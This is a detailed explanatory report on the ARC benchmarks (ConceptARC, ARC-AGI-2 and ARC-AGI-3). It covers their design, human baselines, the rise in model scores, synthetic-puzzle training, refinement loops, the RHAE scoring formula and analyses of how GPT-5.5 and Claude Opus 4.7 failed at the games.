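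They tested only models whose weights are public. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its mistakes had been spread at random over the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles. If it had either applied the right rule perfectly to all ten grids or failed them all, the figure would have been 63%. Its mistakes seem to come from some mix of partial rules, careless errors and rules that change from one attempt to the next. Beger and colleagues had seen rules change in this way when they ran their three models three times on 48 grids. The stated rules fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the grids.

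The 23% may understate the share of rules that Qwen understood. A solver that knew every rule but miscoloured one grid in ten on average would get all ten grids right in only 35% of puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues compared models only with one another, so it isn't clear how many people would get all ten right.

Scores for a concept also depend on the form the answer must take. In the original ConceptARC, the answer to a "count" puzzle is often just a short row of cells, and o3 scored 80% on these puzzles against 61% for people. On "clean up" puzzles, which require copying a whole grid without its stray cells, o3 scored 47% and people 89%. In the new collection, the solver shows a count by drawing coloured bars over the original grid, and "count" became one of the hardest concepts, with Qwen at 33%. o3 and Qwen are different models, but it seems unlikely that counting ability explains the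 whole difference between their scores.

The new puzzles were harder overall. The language models averaged 54% on the original collection and 31% on the new one. The original has been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on it. They may also have pieced together answers from similar puzzles, a problem that *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* lists separately as "approximate retrieval".

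Mondorf and colleagues also examined the numbers that represent a puzzle inside Qwen once the model has read the puzzle's examples. They tested whether puzzles of the same kind had more similar representations than puzzles of different kinds. This held in up to 73% of comparisons when puzzles were grouped by action, such as recolouring or moving. At the same point in the network, it held in 65% when they were grouped by the 16 concepts, and chance would give 50%. The model therefore seems to have formed its own abstractions, which only partly match the designers'. The researchers haven't shown that it relies on them when it answers.

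They also trained a small network from scratch on the worked examples. With three examples per puzzle, it solved 18% of the test grids and got all ten right in 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, it solved 77% of the grids and got all ten right in 58% of puzzles, far more than Qwen. Three examples often fit several possible rules, and the extra examples rule out many of the shortcuts. People can solve the original ConceptARC puzzles from two to four examples, presumably because they already expect rules about objects and positions.

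## ARC-AGI-2: harder grids and training aimed at them

ConceptARC's puzzles are easier than those in ARC-AGI-1, but Chollet's team made its next set, ARC-AGI-2, harder. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids and the two tries per test grid, but each puzzle combines more rules. Language models solved about 3% of the puzzles in May 2025, and by February 2026 the best score was 84.6%. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 had taken five years to reach that level. Better reasoning and practice on this type of puzzle probably both contributed to the rise, but it is hard to work out how much each did.

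### Faults in ARC-AGI-1

Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021. By then they knew that brute-force search had solved about half of the private puzzles in the 2020 competition. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* quotes the competition's winner as saying, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI."

The private puzzles had other faults. Competitions kept reusing the same 100, and the public puzzles turned out to be easier, so public scores predicted private scores poorly. Only two people had tried the private puzzles under the organisers' supervision, and they scored 97% and 98%. Two people are too few to show how the average person would do, and scores that high leave almost no room to measure a better solver.

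The foundation enlarged each evaluation set to 120 puzzles and removed every puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved. It divided the puzzles so that people's average success differed by no more than one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private sets. Reviewers also looked for pairs of puzzles that a single program could solve and made sure none remained in the final sets. During a competition, entrants now see only their semi-private scores. The organisers calculate the private scores once, after the deadline, so teams can no longer adjust their programs to the private puzzles by trial and error.

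ARC-AGI-2's designers removed puzzles that older programs could solve, which resembles the adversarial filtering behind WinoGrande and likewise guarantees part of the fall in those programs' scores. The 2020 winner scored 17.0% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 1.6% on the new ones. Newer search programs do better. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program without any neural network that solves 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 is still much more resistant to search than ARC-AGI-1.

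### Puzzles that combine several rules

Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have one main rule, such as "objects fall down". In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In another, the solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the last one went. In a third, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side.

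Some puzzles contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. One public puzzle has a key made of coloured rectangles with holes in them, along with other shapes that need colouring. Suppose the key shows a blue rectangle with one hole, a red one with two and a green one with three. The details here are invented, but the rule is the real one. The solver could reason as follows:

1. The rectangles are the same in the "before" and "after" grids, so they are probably there to provide information.
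2. The other shapes change only in colour. Large and small shapes both turn red, so size doesn't decide the colour.
3. Every shape that turned red has two holes, like the red rectangle. The number of holes must therefore decide the colour.
4. In the test grid, count the holes in each shape, find the rectangle with the same number, and copy its colour.

A solver has to learn to consult the key, because one that had learned "two holes means red" would fail on a test grid whose key paired two holes with yellow.

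In early tests on puzzles where rectangles stand for something else, reasoning models checked for symmetry, tried mirroring the grid and identified connected elements, but never treated the rectangles as symbols (ARC Prize, 2025). The same models could reliably find and apply the rules when a puzzle had only one or a few that covered the whole grid.

Combining rules also means that a blind search needs far more computation, because it has to find a longer program. The puzzles are harder for people too. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an average time of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report a lower average for ARC-AGI-2, 2.7 minutes, which is still more than five times the ARC-AGI-1 average. The launch announcement nevertheless claimed that the new version kept "the same relative ease for humans".

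### Testing the puzzles on 407 people

Chollet and colleagues held three rounds of testing between November 2024 and May 2025. Up to 34 people at a time worked alone at computers in a conference room. Each received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. A candidate puzzle advanced only if at least two people solved it.

This requirement was looser than it sounds, because about a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one test grid and a person counted as a solver at this stage after getting one of them right. Chollet and colleagues add that two testers completed every puzzle in the final evaluation sets.

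A very hard puzzle could also get the two solvers it needed by luck, as the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out. If nine people try a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve, at least two will solve it about a quarter of the time. By the post's count, more than 300 candidate puzzles failed to get two solvers, so the designers had written plenty of puzzles this hard, and some may have ended up in the test.

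The post also suggests some puzzles may have several equally good answers. ARC Prize acknowledges that a few are ambiguous and gives this as one reason for allowing two tries. But if a puzzle had three equally good answers, even a perfect solver with two tries would fail it a third of the time. Models now score over 90%, so such puzzles can't be common, unless the models have learned from the public puzzles which answers the designers tend to prefer.

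### Why the human average ranges from 53% to 75%

Different sources give very different averages for people, depending on which puzzles and attempts they count:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved |
| 75% | The success rate on each puzzle, averaged over the puzzles |
| 66% | Successful attempts as a share of all attempts, apparently on the puzzles that the designers kept |
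| 62% | The same share for all candidates, including the ones they dropped |
| 60% | The average person's score in the launch announcement, on the semi-private puzzles according to a note there |
| 53% or less | An outside estimate for the semi-private puzzles |

Part of the gap between 75% and 66% comes from how the averages are calculated. Suppose two people try an easy puzzle and both solve it, while ten people try a hard puzzle and five solve it. The success rates are 100% and 50%, so the average over puzzles is 75%, but only seven of the twelve attempts succeeded, which is 58%. Averaging over puzzles gives each puzzle the same weight, regardless of how many people tried it.

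The 75% also seems to include the public training set, where the designers put the puzzles that most people found easy. According to the LessWrong post's reading of a published chart, about 6.4 people solved the typical training puzzle, compared with 4.8 for the typical semi-private one. Chollet and colleagues report that nine or ten people tried each candidate puzzle on average, so 4.8 solvers implies a success rate of 53% or lower. This estimate is rough because the average for the semi-private puzzles may have been different.

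ARC Prize published the 60% figure before the last round of testing, without showing the calculation. Even so, 60% and 53% are better comparisons for an AI system's semi-private score than 75% is, because they refer to the same puzzles.

All of these averages probably understate what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, so anyone who looked briefly at a hard puzzle and moved on failed it. Participants earned $5 per solution and had only 90 minutes, which encouraged them to skip hard puzzles. A patient person with no time limit might do much better, but no published test has measured how much.

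### From 3% to 95%

When the benchmark launched, language models without a reasoning stage scored 0%. ARC Prize estimated that the preview version of o3 would score about 4% at its lower setting and perhaps 15% to 20% at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. The released version scored 3.0% at medium effort. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that at high effort it failed to respond or ran out of time on most puzzles. Chollet and colleagues regard any score under 5% as noise, so at first the test could hardly distinguish one system from another.

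The table shows how scores rose. The two offline entries come from the annual competition, in which programs run without internet access.

| Date | System | Score | Test set | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% | Semi-private | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC (offline) | 24.03% | Private | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private | $2.20 |
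| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | Semi-private | $1.90 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Semi-private | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | – | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | Semi-private | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% (OpenAI's own figure) | – | – |
| December 2026 | Fields Model (offline) | 91.25% | Private | – |

GPT-5.2 scored about the same as the average person on the semi-private puzzles, and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored far higher, at 84.6%. IntuitionLabs, a company that publishes a comparison of models, dates that score to February 2026, and the LessWrong post rounds it to 85%. The scores from July 2026 onwards are too close together to rank the systems. On a set of 120 puzzles, 92.5% and 95.0% differ by three puzzles, which could easily be due to chance.

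The designers had wanted a wider useful range than ARC-AGI-1 offered. The range was wide, but models crossed most of it in nine months.

### The offline competition

In the 2025 competition, entrants submitted a program that had 12 hours to solve 240 puzzles on four graphics processors, without internet access. These limits allowed about $50 of computing, or 20 cents per puzzle.

NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won that year with 24.03%, and the runner-up scored 16.53%. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had tested by early December solved 37.6% of the semi-private puzzles, at eleven times NVARC's cost per puzzle.

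A year later the winning score was 91.25%. The press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) names the winner as Yi-Chia Chen, who competed with the Fields Model Initiative, a Vienna research group. It also reports that four of the 3,543 teams passed 85%, which no team had reached in earlier years. The release is the winning side's account, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the same figures and attributes them to the results the foundation released on 4 December 2026. The winners have published their code, so other researchers can check the claim.

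Better methods may not explain all of the jump from 24% to 91%. The 2026 rules, published as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, left hardware limits to be announced later, so the programs may have had more computing power than in 2025. The result still matters for judging the commercial scores, because it shows that a system can score this high without having seen leaked puzzles. No company had ever received the private puzzles, and a program built from openly available models solved nine-tenths of them.

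### Training on puzzles that a computer can check

Hiding the puzzles doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. Chollet made his puzzles by hand, but a developer can write a program that generates similar ones. Grid puzzles suit this kind of training because a computer can produce them in any quantity and mark the answers without help. The process works like this:

1. **Generate puzzles.** A developer writes short programs that transform grids, or has a language model write them. One program might colour each shape according to its number of holes. Running it on random "before" grids produces the "after" grids, so the developer already has the right answers.
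2. **Solve them.** The model tries each puzzle many times and writes out its reasoning.
3. **Verify the answers.** A computer compares each answer with the correct grid and discards the attempts that got it wrong.
4. **Train on the reasoning.** The developer adjusts the model's weights to make the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely.
5. **Repeat.** The improved model solves puzzles that it couldn't solve before, which provides new reasoning to train on. The developer replaces puzzles that have become too easy.

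Even a weak model can start this process. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts and makes 20 attempts at each of 10,000 puzzles, it produces 10,000 correct solutions without anyone having to write or mark them.

Automatic grading that checks only the final grid also gives credit for answers reached through the kind of unintended rules that ConceptARC revealed, although adding more test grids to each puzzle reduces this problem.

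Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that NVARC relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and, like earlier winners, trained on each test puzzle's examples. They gave second prize for papers to SOAR, a system in which a language model searches for programs that solve the puzzles and then trains on the record of its own search. SOAR needs no human-written solutions and, according to ARC Prize, raised the score of an open-source approach on ARC-AGI-1 to as much as 52%.

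Whether the large laboratories train their systems for ARC is less clear. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) claims that they are tuning their systems to ARC's logic, but it cites no laboratory's description of such training. The laboratories have a reason to do so, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores when they released models in 2025.

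One improvement in ARC-AGI-2 may have made this training more effective. The designers matched the public and hidden sets closely so that scores on them would be comparable, but the more alike the sets are, the more a developer can learn about the hidden puzzles by studying the public ones. Chollet and colleagues now recognise this as a new kind of overfitting, in which a model has been trained on so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones are no longer really new to it, even though it has memorised none of them. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones.

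### Refinement loops

Software can also raise a model's score without further training. A **refinement loop** makes the model repeatedly improve its answer to a puzzle, using a signal of how good the latest attempt is. The worked examples supply this signal, because a program that doesn't reproduce them must be wrong.

The company Poetiq built a loop of this kind around commercial models. Its software prompts the model to write a program for the puzzle, runs the program on the worked examples, and returns any errors to the model to correct. It does this in several independent runs and combines the results. In ARC Prize's test with Gemini 3 Pro, the loop raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Poetiq reported a score of 75% with GPT-5.2 for under $8 per puzzle, but on the public puzzles.

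Among other refinement loops, Jeremy Berman's entry in the 2025 paper competition improves instructions written in ordinary language, while Eric Pang's improves Python programs and saves useful pieces of code for later puzzles. A reasoning model does something similar when it detects an error within its chain of reasoning and tries again. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

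The gain of 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro can't be due to extra training on puzzles, because the loop used the same model. It shows that the model could often produce the right program but needed a way to recognise and repair a wrong one, which Poetiq's software provided by running the code on the examples. Most other tasks don't come with examples that expose a wrong answer. Someone who asks an assistant for a clinical trial's enrolment figure, as in GAIA, has nothing comparable to check the answer against.

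One observer objected that Poetiq's method was specific to ARC-AGI and might not work on practical problems. Poetiq replied that the puzzle solver is specialised but comes from a general system for building such solvers. ARC Prize agrees that the loops it has seen are specific to one kind of task, although it expects more general ones wherever a program can check the results.

### What the colour code shows

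The best evidence that a laboratory's model had learned from ARC material is that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, without being prompted to. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green, and assigning ten colours to ten digits at random would get both of these right about once in 90 times. The model also had to recognise from the digits alone that this was the kind of puzzle in which they stand for colours.

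The model could have learned the colour code from the 1,000 training puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for developers to use, or from public software and articles about the benchmark, so its familiarity with ARC doesn't mean that Google did anything improper. The foundation says that models may have become overfitted "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell".

The colour code also doesn't show how much the exposure helped. Someone who knows that 3 means green still has to find the puzzle's rule. ARC Prize believes that familiarity raises scores but says it doesn't know by how much. The best hint is the experiment in which GPT-5.2 lost 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 when researchers replaced the digits with symbols. If that loss was entirely due to unfamiliar notation, and if something similar held for ARC-AGI-2, familiarity with the digits would explain only a small part of a rise from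 3% to over 90%. Familiarity with the rules could explain more, but replacing the digits wouldn't reveal that effect.

### Whether the models reason better

The foundation thinks the progress is real despite the overfitting. It believes reasoning models have some fluid intelligence and can adapt to tasks that differ from their training tasks, as long as they know the general domain. It points out that in 2025 such models also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at the ICPC, a university programming contest. Training on coloured grids is unlikely to have produced those results.

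The contest results make it more likely that reasoning improved in general, but mathematics and programming, like grid puzzles, have plenty of training material and answers that a computer can often check. ARC Prize similarly says that current systems can reliably automate a type of task if it meets both conditions, whereas human reasoning is "not bound to knowledge". That seems to overstate human ability, since people do much worse on the same puzzles when the grids are presented as lists of numbers.

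Small networks provide a rough test of how far practice on puzzles alone can go. Cognizant's network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, or 22% when eight such networks were combined. Faisal reports 35.69% for another small network trained from scratch. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Training on puzzles was enough for a small network to do well on ARC-AGI-1, where each puzzle has one main rule, but small networks did much less well on ARC-AGI-2, where they had to combine several. The large models must have had something more, which could be their size, their broader training or far more practice puzzles.

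A laboratory could settle much of this by training two copies of a model, one with grid puzzles and one without, and comparing them on the hidden sets. Without that comparison, the high scores are good evidence that models can work out new combinations of rules in coloured grids, since each hidden puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples. They are weaker evidence of efficient learning in Chollet's sense. GPT-5.2's cost of $1.90 per puzzle is less than the $17 that ARC Prize spent on its human testers, or the $2 to $5 it thinks people would need, but it excludes the cost of training the model.

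## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions, scored against people

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player must discover what the buttons do, what the objects on the screen are for and what counts as winning. A grid puzzle, by contrast, gives the solver all the information at once, in a few worked examples and a test grid to fill in. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who were also playing the game for the first time.

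### What the player sees and does

The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player sees the grid, or a sequence of grids if something is moving, and chooses one action. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. The ARC Prize Foundation's documentation lists four actions that usually mean up, down, left and right, and a fifth that depends on the game and might, for example, rotate or attach an object. Some games also let the player click on a cell or undo the last action. A player who gets stuck can restart the level, but the restart counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

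Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned with something new. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026).

In one of these games, cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture in the top left corner. The games have codes instead of names because a name might give away the aim. cd82 requires all four abilities the designers want to test. The player has to explore, because pressing the buttons is the only way to find out what they do. Modelling means turning the results into rules, for example that one button turns the bucket and another dips it. The player also has to set a goal, since nobody tells them to copy the picture. Planning means choosing a sequence of turns and dips, and changing it if the result looks wrong. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tested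 mainly modelling.

The games assume only core knowledge, which in *ARC-AGI-3* includes simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar objects such as keys. The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then explains only how to reply.

### Keeping the hidden games unfamiliar

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The public games are easier, and the designers gave the hidden games different mechanics, whereas in ARC-AGI-2 they had matched the sets closely. A developer who trained a system on thousands of imitations of the public games would therefore be preparing it for a somewhat different test, though outsiders can't check how different.

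Every game also had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the collection. In practice, the designers considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. For example, two games that each need a 100-line program would be too alike if a single program of 100 lines or fewer could solve both.

This standard is lenient. If the shortest possible solution to each game is 100 lines, no shorter program can solve both, so the pair fails only when the second game requires no extra code. Two games that share half their rules would need about 150 lines together and would pass. Real programs are rarely as short as possible, which makes the check somewhat stricter in practice, but it mainly catches near-copies.

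The designers also tested the games with random play. A program that pressed buttons at random was not supposed to complete any level within 50,000 actions, or any level after the first within a million. They mapped the positions a player could reach in a level to estimate how often random play would win, and set the limit at once in 10,000 tries. First levels seem to be exempt from this limit, because random play wins the first level of ls20, in which the player carries a symbol across a map, once in 355 tries.

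A program can do better than chance without understanding much. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a trial contest with three public and three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, so that it made fewer clicks that did nothing. It completed 18 levels in about 256,000 actions and scored 12.58%. The foundation concluded that some of the trial games were too easy to solve by random search.

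### Scoring by the number of actions

Two other entries in the trial contest show that the foundation wanted to reward completing levels in few actions. An entry that completed one level in 79 actions scored 3.70%, slightly more than the 3.64% scored by an entry that completed 12 levels in about 278,000 actions.

The final benchmark penalises wasted actions even more heavily. Its score is called **Relative Human Action Efficiency**, or RHAE. If people's baseline for level ℓ is $h_\ell$ actions and the agent completes the level in $a_\ell$, the level score is:

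$$S_\ell=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the game score is:

$$E=\min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1\cdot S_1+2\cdot S_2+\dots+k\cdot S_k}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

The second fraction is an average weighted by level number, so the last level of a five-level game counts five times as much as the first. The first fraction caps the score at the weighted share of levels the agent completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

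Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels. It matches the human action count on level 1, needs twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15 = 2.25/15 = 15%. An agent that finished all five levels using twice the human count on each would score 25%.

The penalty grows quickly:

| Agent's actions as a multiple of the human baseline | Level score |
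|---|---|
| 0.9 | 115% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 44% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 4% |

The foundation adapted the idea from robot navigation, where researchers score a robot on whether it reaches its destination and how direct its path is. The foundation squares the ratio because an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person would otherwise get half the credit, which the designers considered too much. The changelog of the *ARC-AGI Toolkit*, the software for running the games, dates the squaring and the level weights to 9 March 2026, about two weeks before the launch.

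Sources disagree on whether the cap of 1.15 applies before or after the ratio is squared. The formula in the April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* applies it before, which would allow a level score of 1.15², or 132%, although the text gives a maximum of 115%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* squares the ratio first and then caps each level's score at 1.15. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the same formula as the methodology, so the real maximum is almost certainly 115%. An agent reaches it by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

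The extra 15% lets an agent make up for a weaker level, but *Witness* (2026), which uses the same score for a different set of games, points out that it cannot make up for an unsolved one. In the five-level game, an agent that earns 115% on each of the first four levels still scores 100% if it needs 19% more actions than the baseline on the last. If it never completes the last level, it can't score more than 10/15, or 67%.

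Official tests also stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because a full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore 4%. The foundation's example, in which an agent takes ten times as many actions as a person and gets 1%, couldn't happen in an official test. An agent stopped by the limit misses out on a score of less than 4% for that level, but because levels come in order, it also loses any chance at the later ones, which count for more.

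RHAE counts only actions that affect the game. A model can reason for an hour or run its own calculations between two moves without losing points. Counting only actions is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much a player learns from each observation, but it leaves out computation, as Chollet's formula did. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* puts the cost of testing GPT-5.5 at about $10,000. If that paid for one run through the 55 semi-private games, each game cost about $180. Human testers were paid about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

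### How well people did

The ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarized the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that these numbers measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is the RHAE score of one model, GPT-5.4.

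The human results come from sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, while the ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of participants as 458. They were members of the public, not selected for any special skill. Session length and pay were similar to those for ARC-AGI-2. Staff asked people to stop after about 20 minutes on a game and made them stop after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

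Participants could play each game only once, so the results measure learning from scratch rather than practice. They could restart a level but not go back to one they had completed. They received the same information as the models, including which actions were available, and nobody told them that the games were a test for AI.

An attempt counted only if it lasted more than 30 actions. The foundation also excluded some people who had rushed through many games with little effort. Unlike the five-second rule in ARC-AGI-2, this filtering could make people look better at the games than they were, because someone who gave up almost immediately wasn't counted as having failed.

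The foundation has published how many people played and finished each public game. A few examples show the range:

| Game | People who played | People who finished |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| su15 | 13 | 3 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 |

People finished the game in 42% of the 342 attempts. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of those attempts, but giving every game equal weight raises the figure only to 45%. In 15 of the 25 games, most players didn't finish. The hidden games are harder, so people probably finished those less often.

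Many of the people who didn't finish a game still completed much of it. The ten most successful players of bp35 all completed at least six of its nine levels, but three of the top ten on sp80 completed only one of its six.

The published results also put an upper limit on the average person's RHAE score for some games. Five of the public games had exactly ten players each, and the foundation lists how many levels each player completed. If everyone had been at least as efficient as the baseline on every level they completed, the average score over the five games would have been 67%. The true average must be lower, because some people needed more actions than the baseline. These five games were easier than most, and players finished them in 28 of 50 attempts.

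One person should therefore expect to score far below 100%. But even an average human score of 30% or 40% would have been about a hundred times that of the models of early 2026.

### The first scoring rules and the April revision

At launch, the human baseline for a level was the second-lowest number of actions among the people who played it. The foundation chose this to keep the standard high without letting one exceptional player set it. Critics objected that the second-best of about ten people is not a typical person. The baseline was also set separately for each level, so no single person necessarily played that well throughout a game. Someone who needed 50% more actions than the baseline on every level would have scored 44%, even after finishing the game.

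The penalty also drew criticism. A model that needs 13 actions where the baseline is 10 loses 41% of the credit, although it is told to win but not to save actions. The foundation replies that blind search should earn very little. That is a good reason to penalise an agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person, but a weaker one when the agent needs only 30% more.

The original cap was 100%, so an agent that beat the baseline by a wide margin on nearly every level still scored below 100% if it fell slightly short of the baseline on one. The cap also meant that a score could not show that a system was better than people.

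After nearly a million plays of the public games, the foundation accepted part of this criticism. It had found at least one level where players couldn't know the best route in advance, so a single unlucky early choice could put the baseline out of reach. It changed the scoring on 14 April, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline is now the median player among those who completed the level, or the less efficient of the middle two if their number is even. The foundation also raised the cap to 115% but kept the squared penalty.

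The scores at launch were as follows:

| Model | Semi-private score, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% |

In the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 scores highest at 0.50%, and the other three models score 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.10%. The foundation estimated that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI, but the best model score rose by only 0.13 points. Scores on the public games are harder to compare over time because the foundation released new versions of 15 of the 25 games on the same day as the new scoring rules.

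Scores barely moved because the models completed so few levels, and an unfinished level scores zero even against an easier baseline. The critics were right that the rules were harsh, but the rules explain only part of the gap between models and people.

They do make very low scores hard to interpret. Suppose each of the 55 semi-private games had six levels. The first level of each would be worth 1/21 of the game score. A model that completed the first level of four games at the human pace, and nothing else, would score 0.35%. A model that completed the first level of 36 games with three times the human number of actions would get the same score, despite making progress in nine times as many games.

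### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 went wrong

A score this low gives little information, so it helps to look at the games themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. The foundation used runs on the public games so that it could show the details without exposing the hidden games. The analysts wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had the AI coding tools Codex and Claude Code compare it with the models' written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

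Most often, the models found what an action did but not how to use it to win. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one button turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another button apply the paint. It never combined the two to copy the picture in the corner, and it scored zero. In cn04, it worked out that it had to rotate a shape and then put it in place, but it wrongly tried to make whole shapes overlap and mistook changes in the top row of the screen for progress.

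The models also confused the games with existing ones, including Tetris, Sokoban and Pong. In ls20, the player has to change a symbol and carry it to a matching object, but GPT-5.5 mistook it for the paddle-and-ball game Breakout and wasted actions testing that idea. The designers had avoided resemblances to existing games, so a model that held on to such a comparison was bound to be misled. Comparing a new game with a familiar one is still a sensible way to begin, and people presumably do it too.

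A third kind of error was winning a level without learning how the game worked. In ka59, the player has to push shapes into matching places, but Opus completed level 1 in 37 actions using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. That theory was enough for a simple level, but on level 2 Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered. In ar25, it identified by its fourth action that the objects moved as mirror images, and it completed level 1. On level 2 it found that it could move the axis of reflection, but then it started following made-up rules about punching holes.

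The published scores for these two games show a weakness in measuring understanding by counting actions. Opus scored 2.04% on ka59, which has seven levels. Level 1 is worth 1/28 of the game, so Opus must have earned about 57% for that level, which puts the human baseline at about 28 actions. It scored 0.15% on ar25, which has eight levels. That implies about 5% for level 1, which means Opus took more than four times as many actions as the human baseline. Under RHAE, Opus got roughly ten times as much credit for level 1 of ka59, which it won with a false theory, as for level 1 of ar25, where it had understood the movement. The heavier weights on later levels are meant to correct for this, and they did here, since Opus earned nothing after level 1 in either game.

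The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus settled on a theory early and acted on it confidently, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but it often failed to act on it. In ar25 it described the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59 it identified the two targets and the second character but never used them to form a plan.

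These examples help show what happened, but the analysis doesn't report how often each error occurred or whether people made the same ones. The standard test also didn't return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the analysts ran the model again with a setup that encouraged it to explain its reasoning. Those explanations may not match how it played in the runs that produced its official score.

Part of the difficulty may come from reading the screen rather than learning the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without receiving the rules, although it had scored under 1% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. People also lost the efficiency advantage they had in the originals. The comparison is rough because the imitations couldn't reproduce rules that depend on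 space, and the semi-private games are harder than the public ones. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the model was simply unable to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game.

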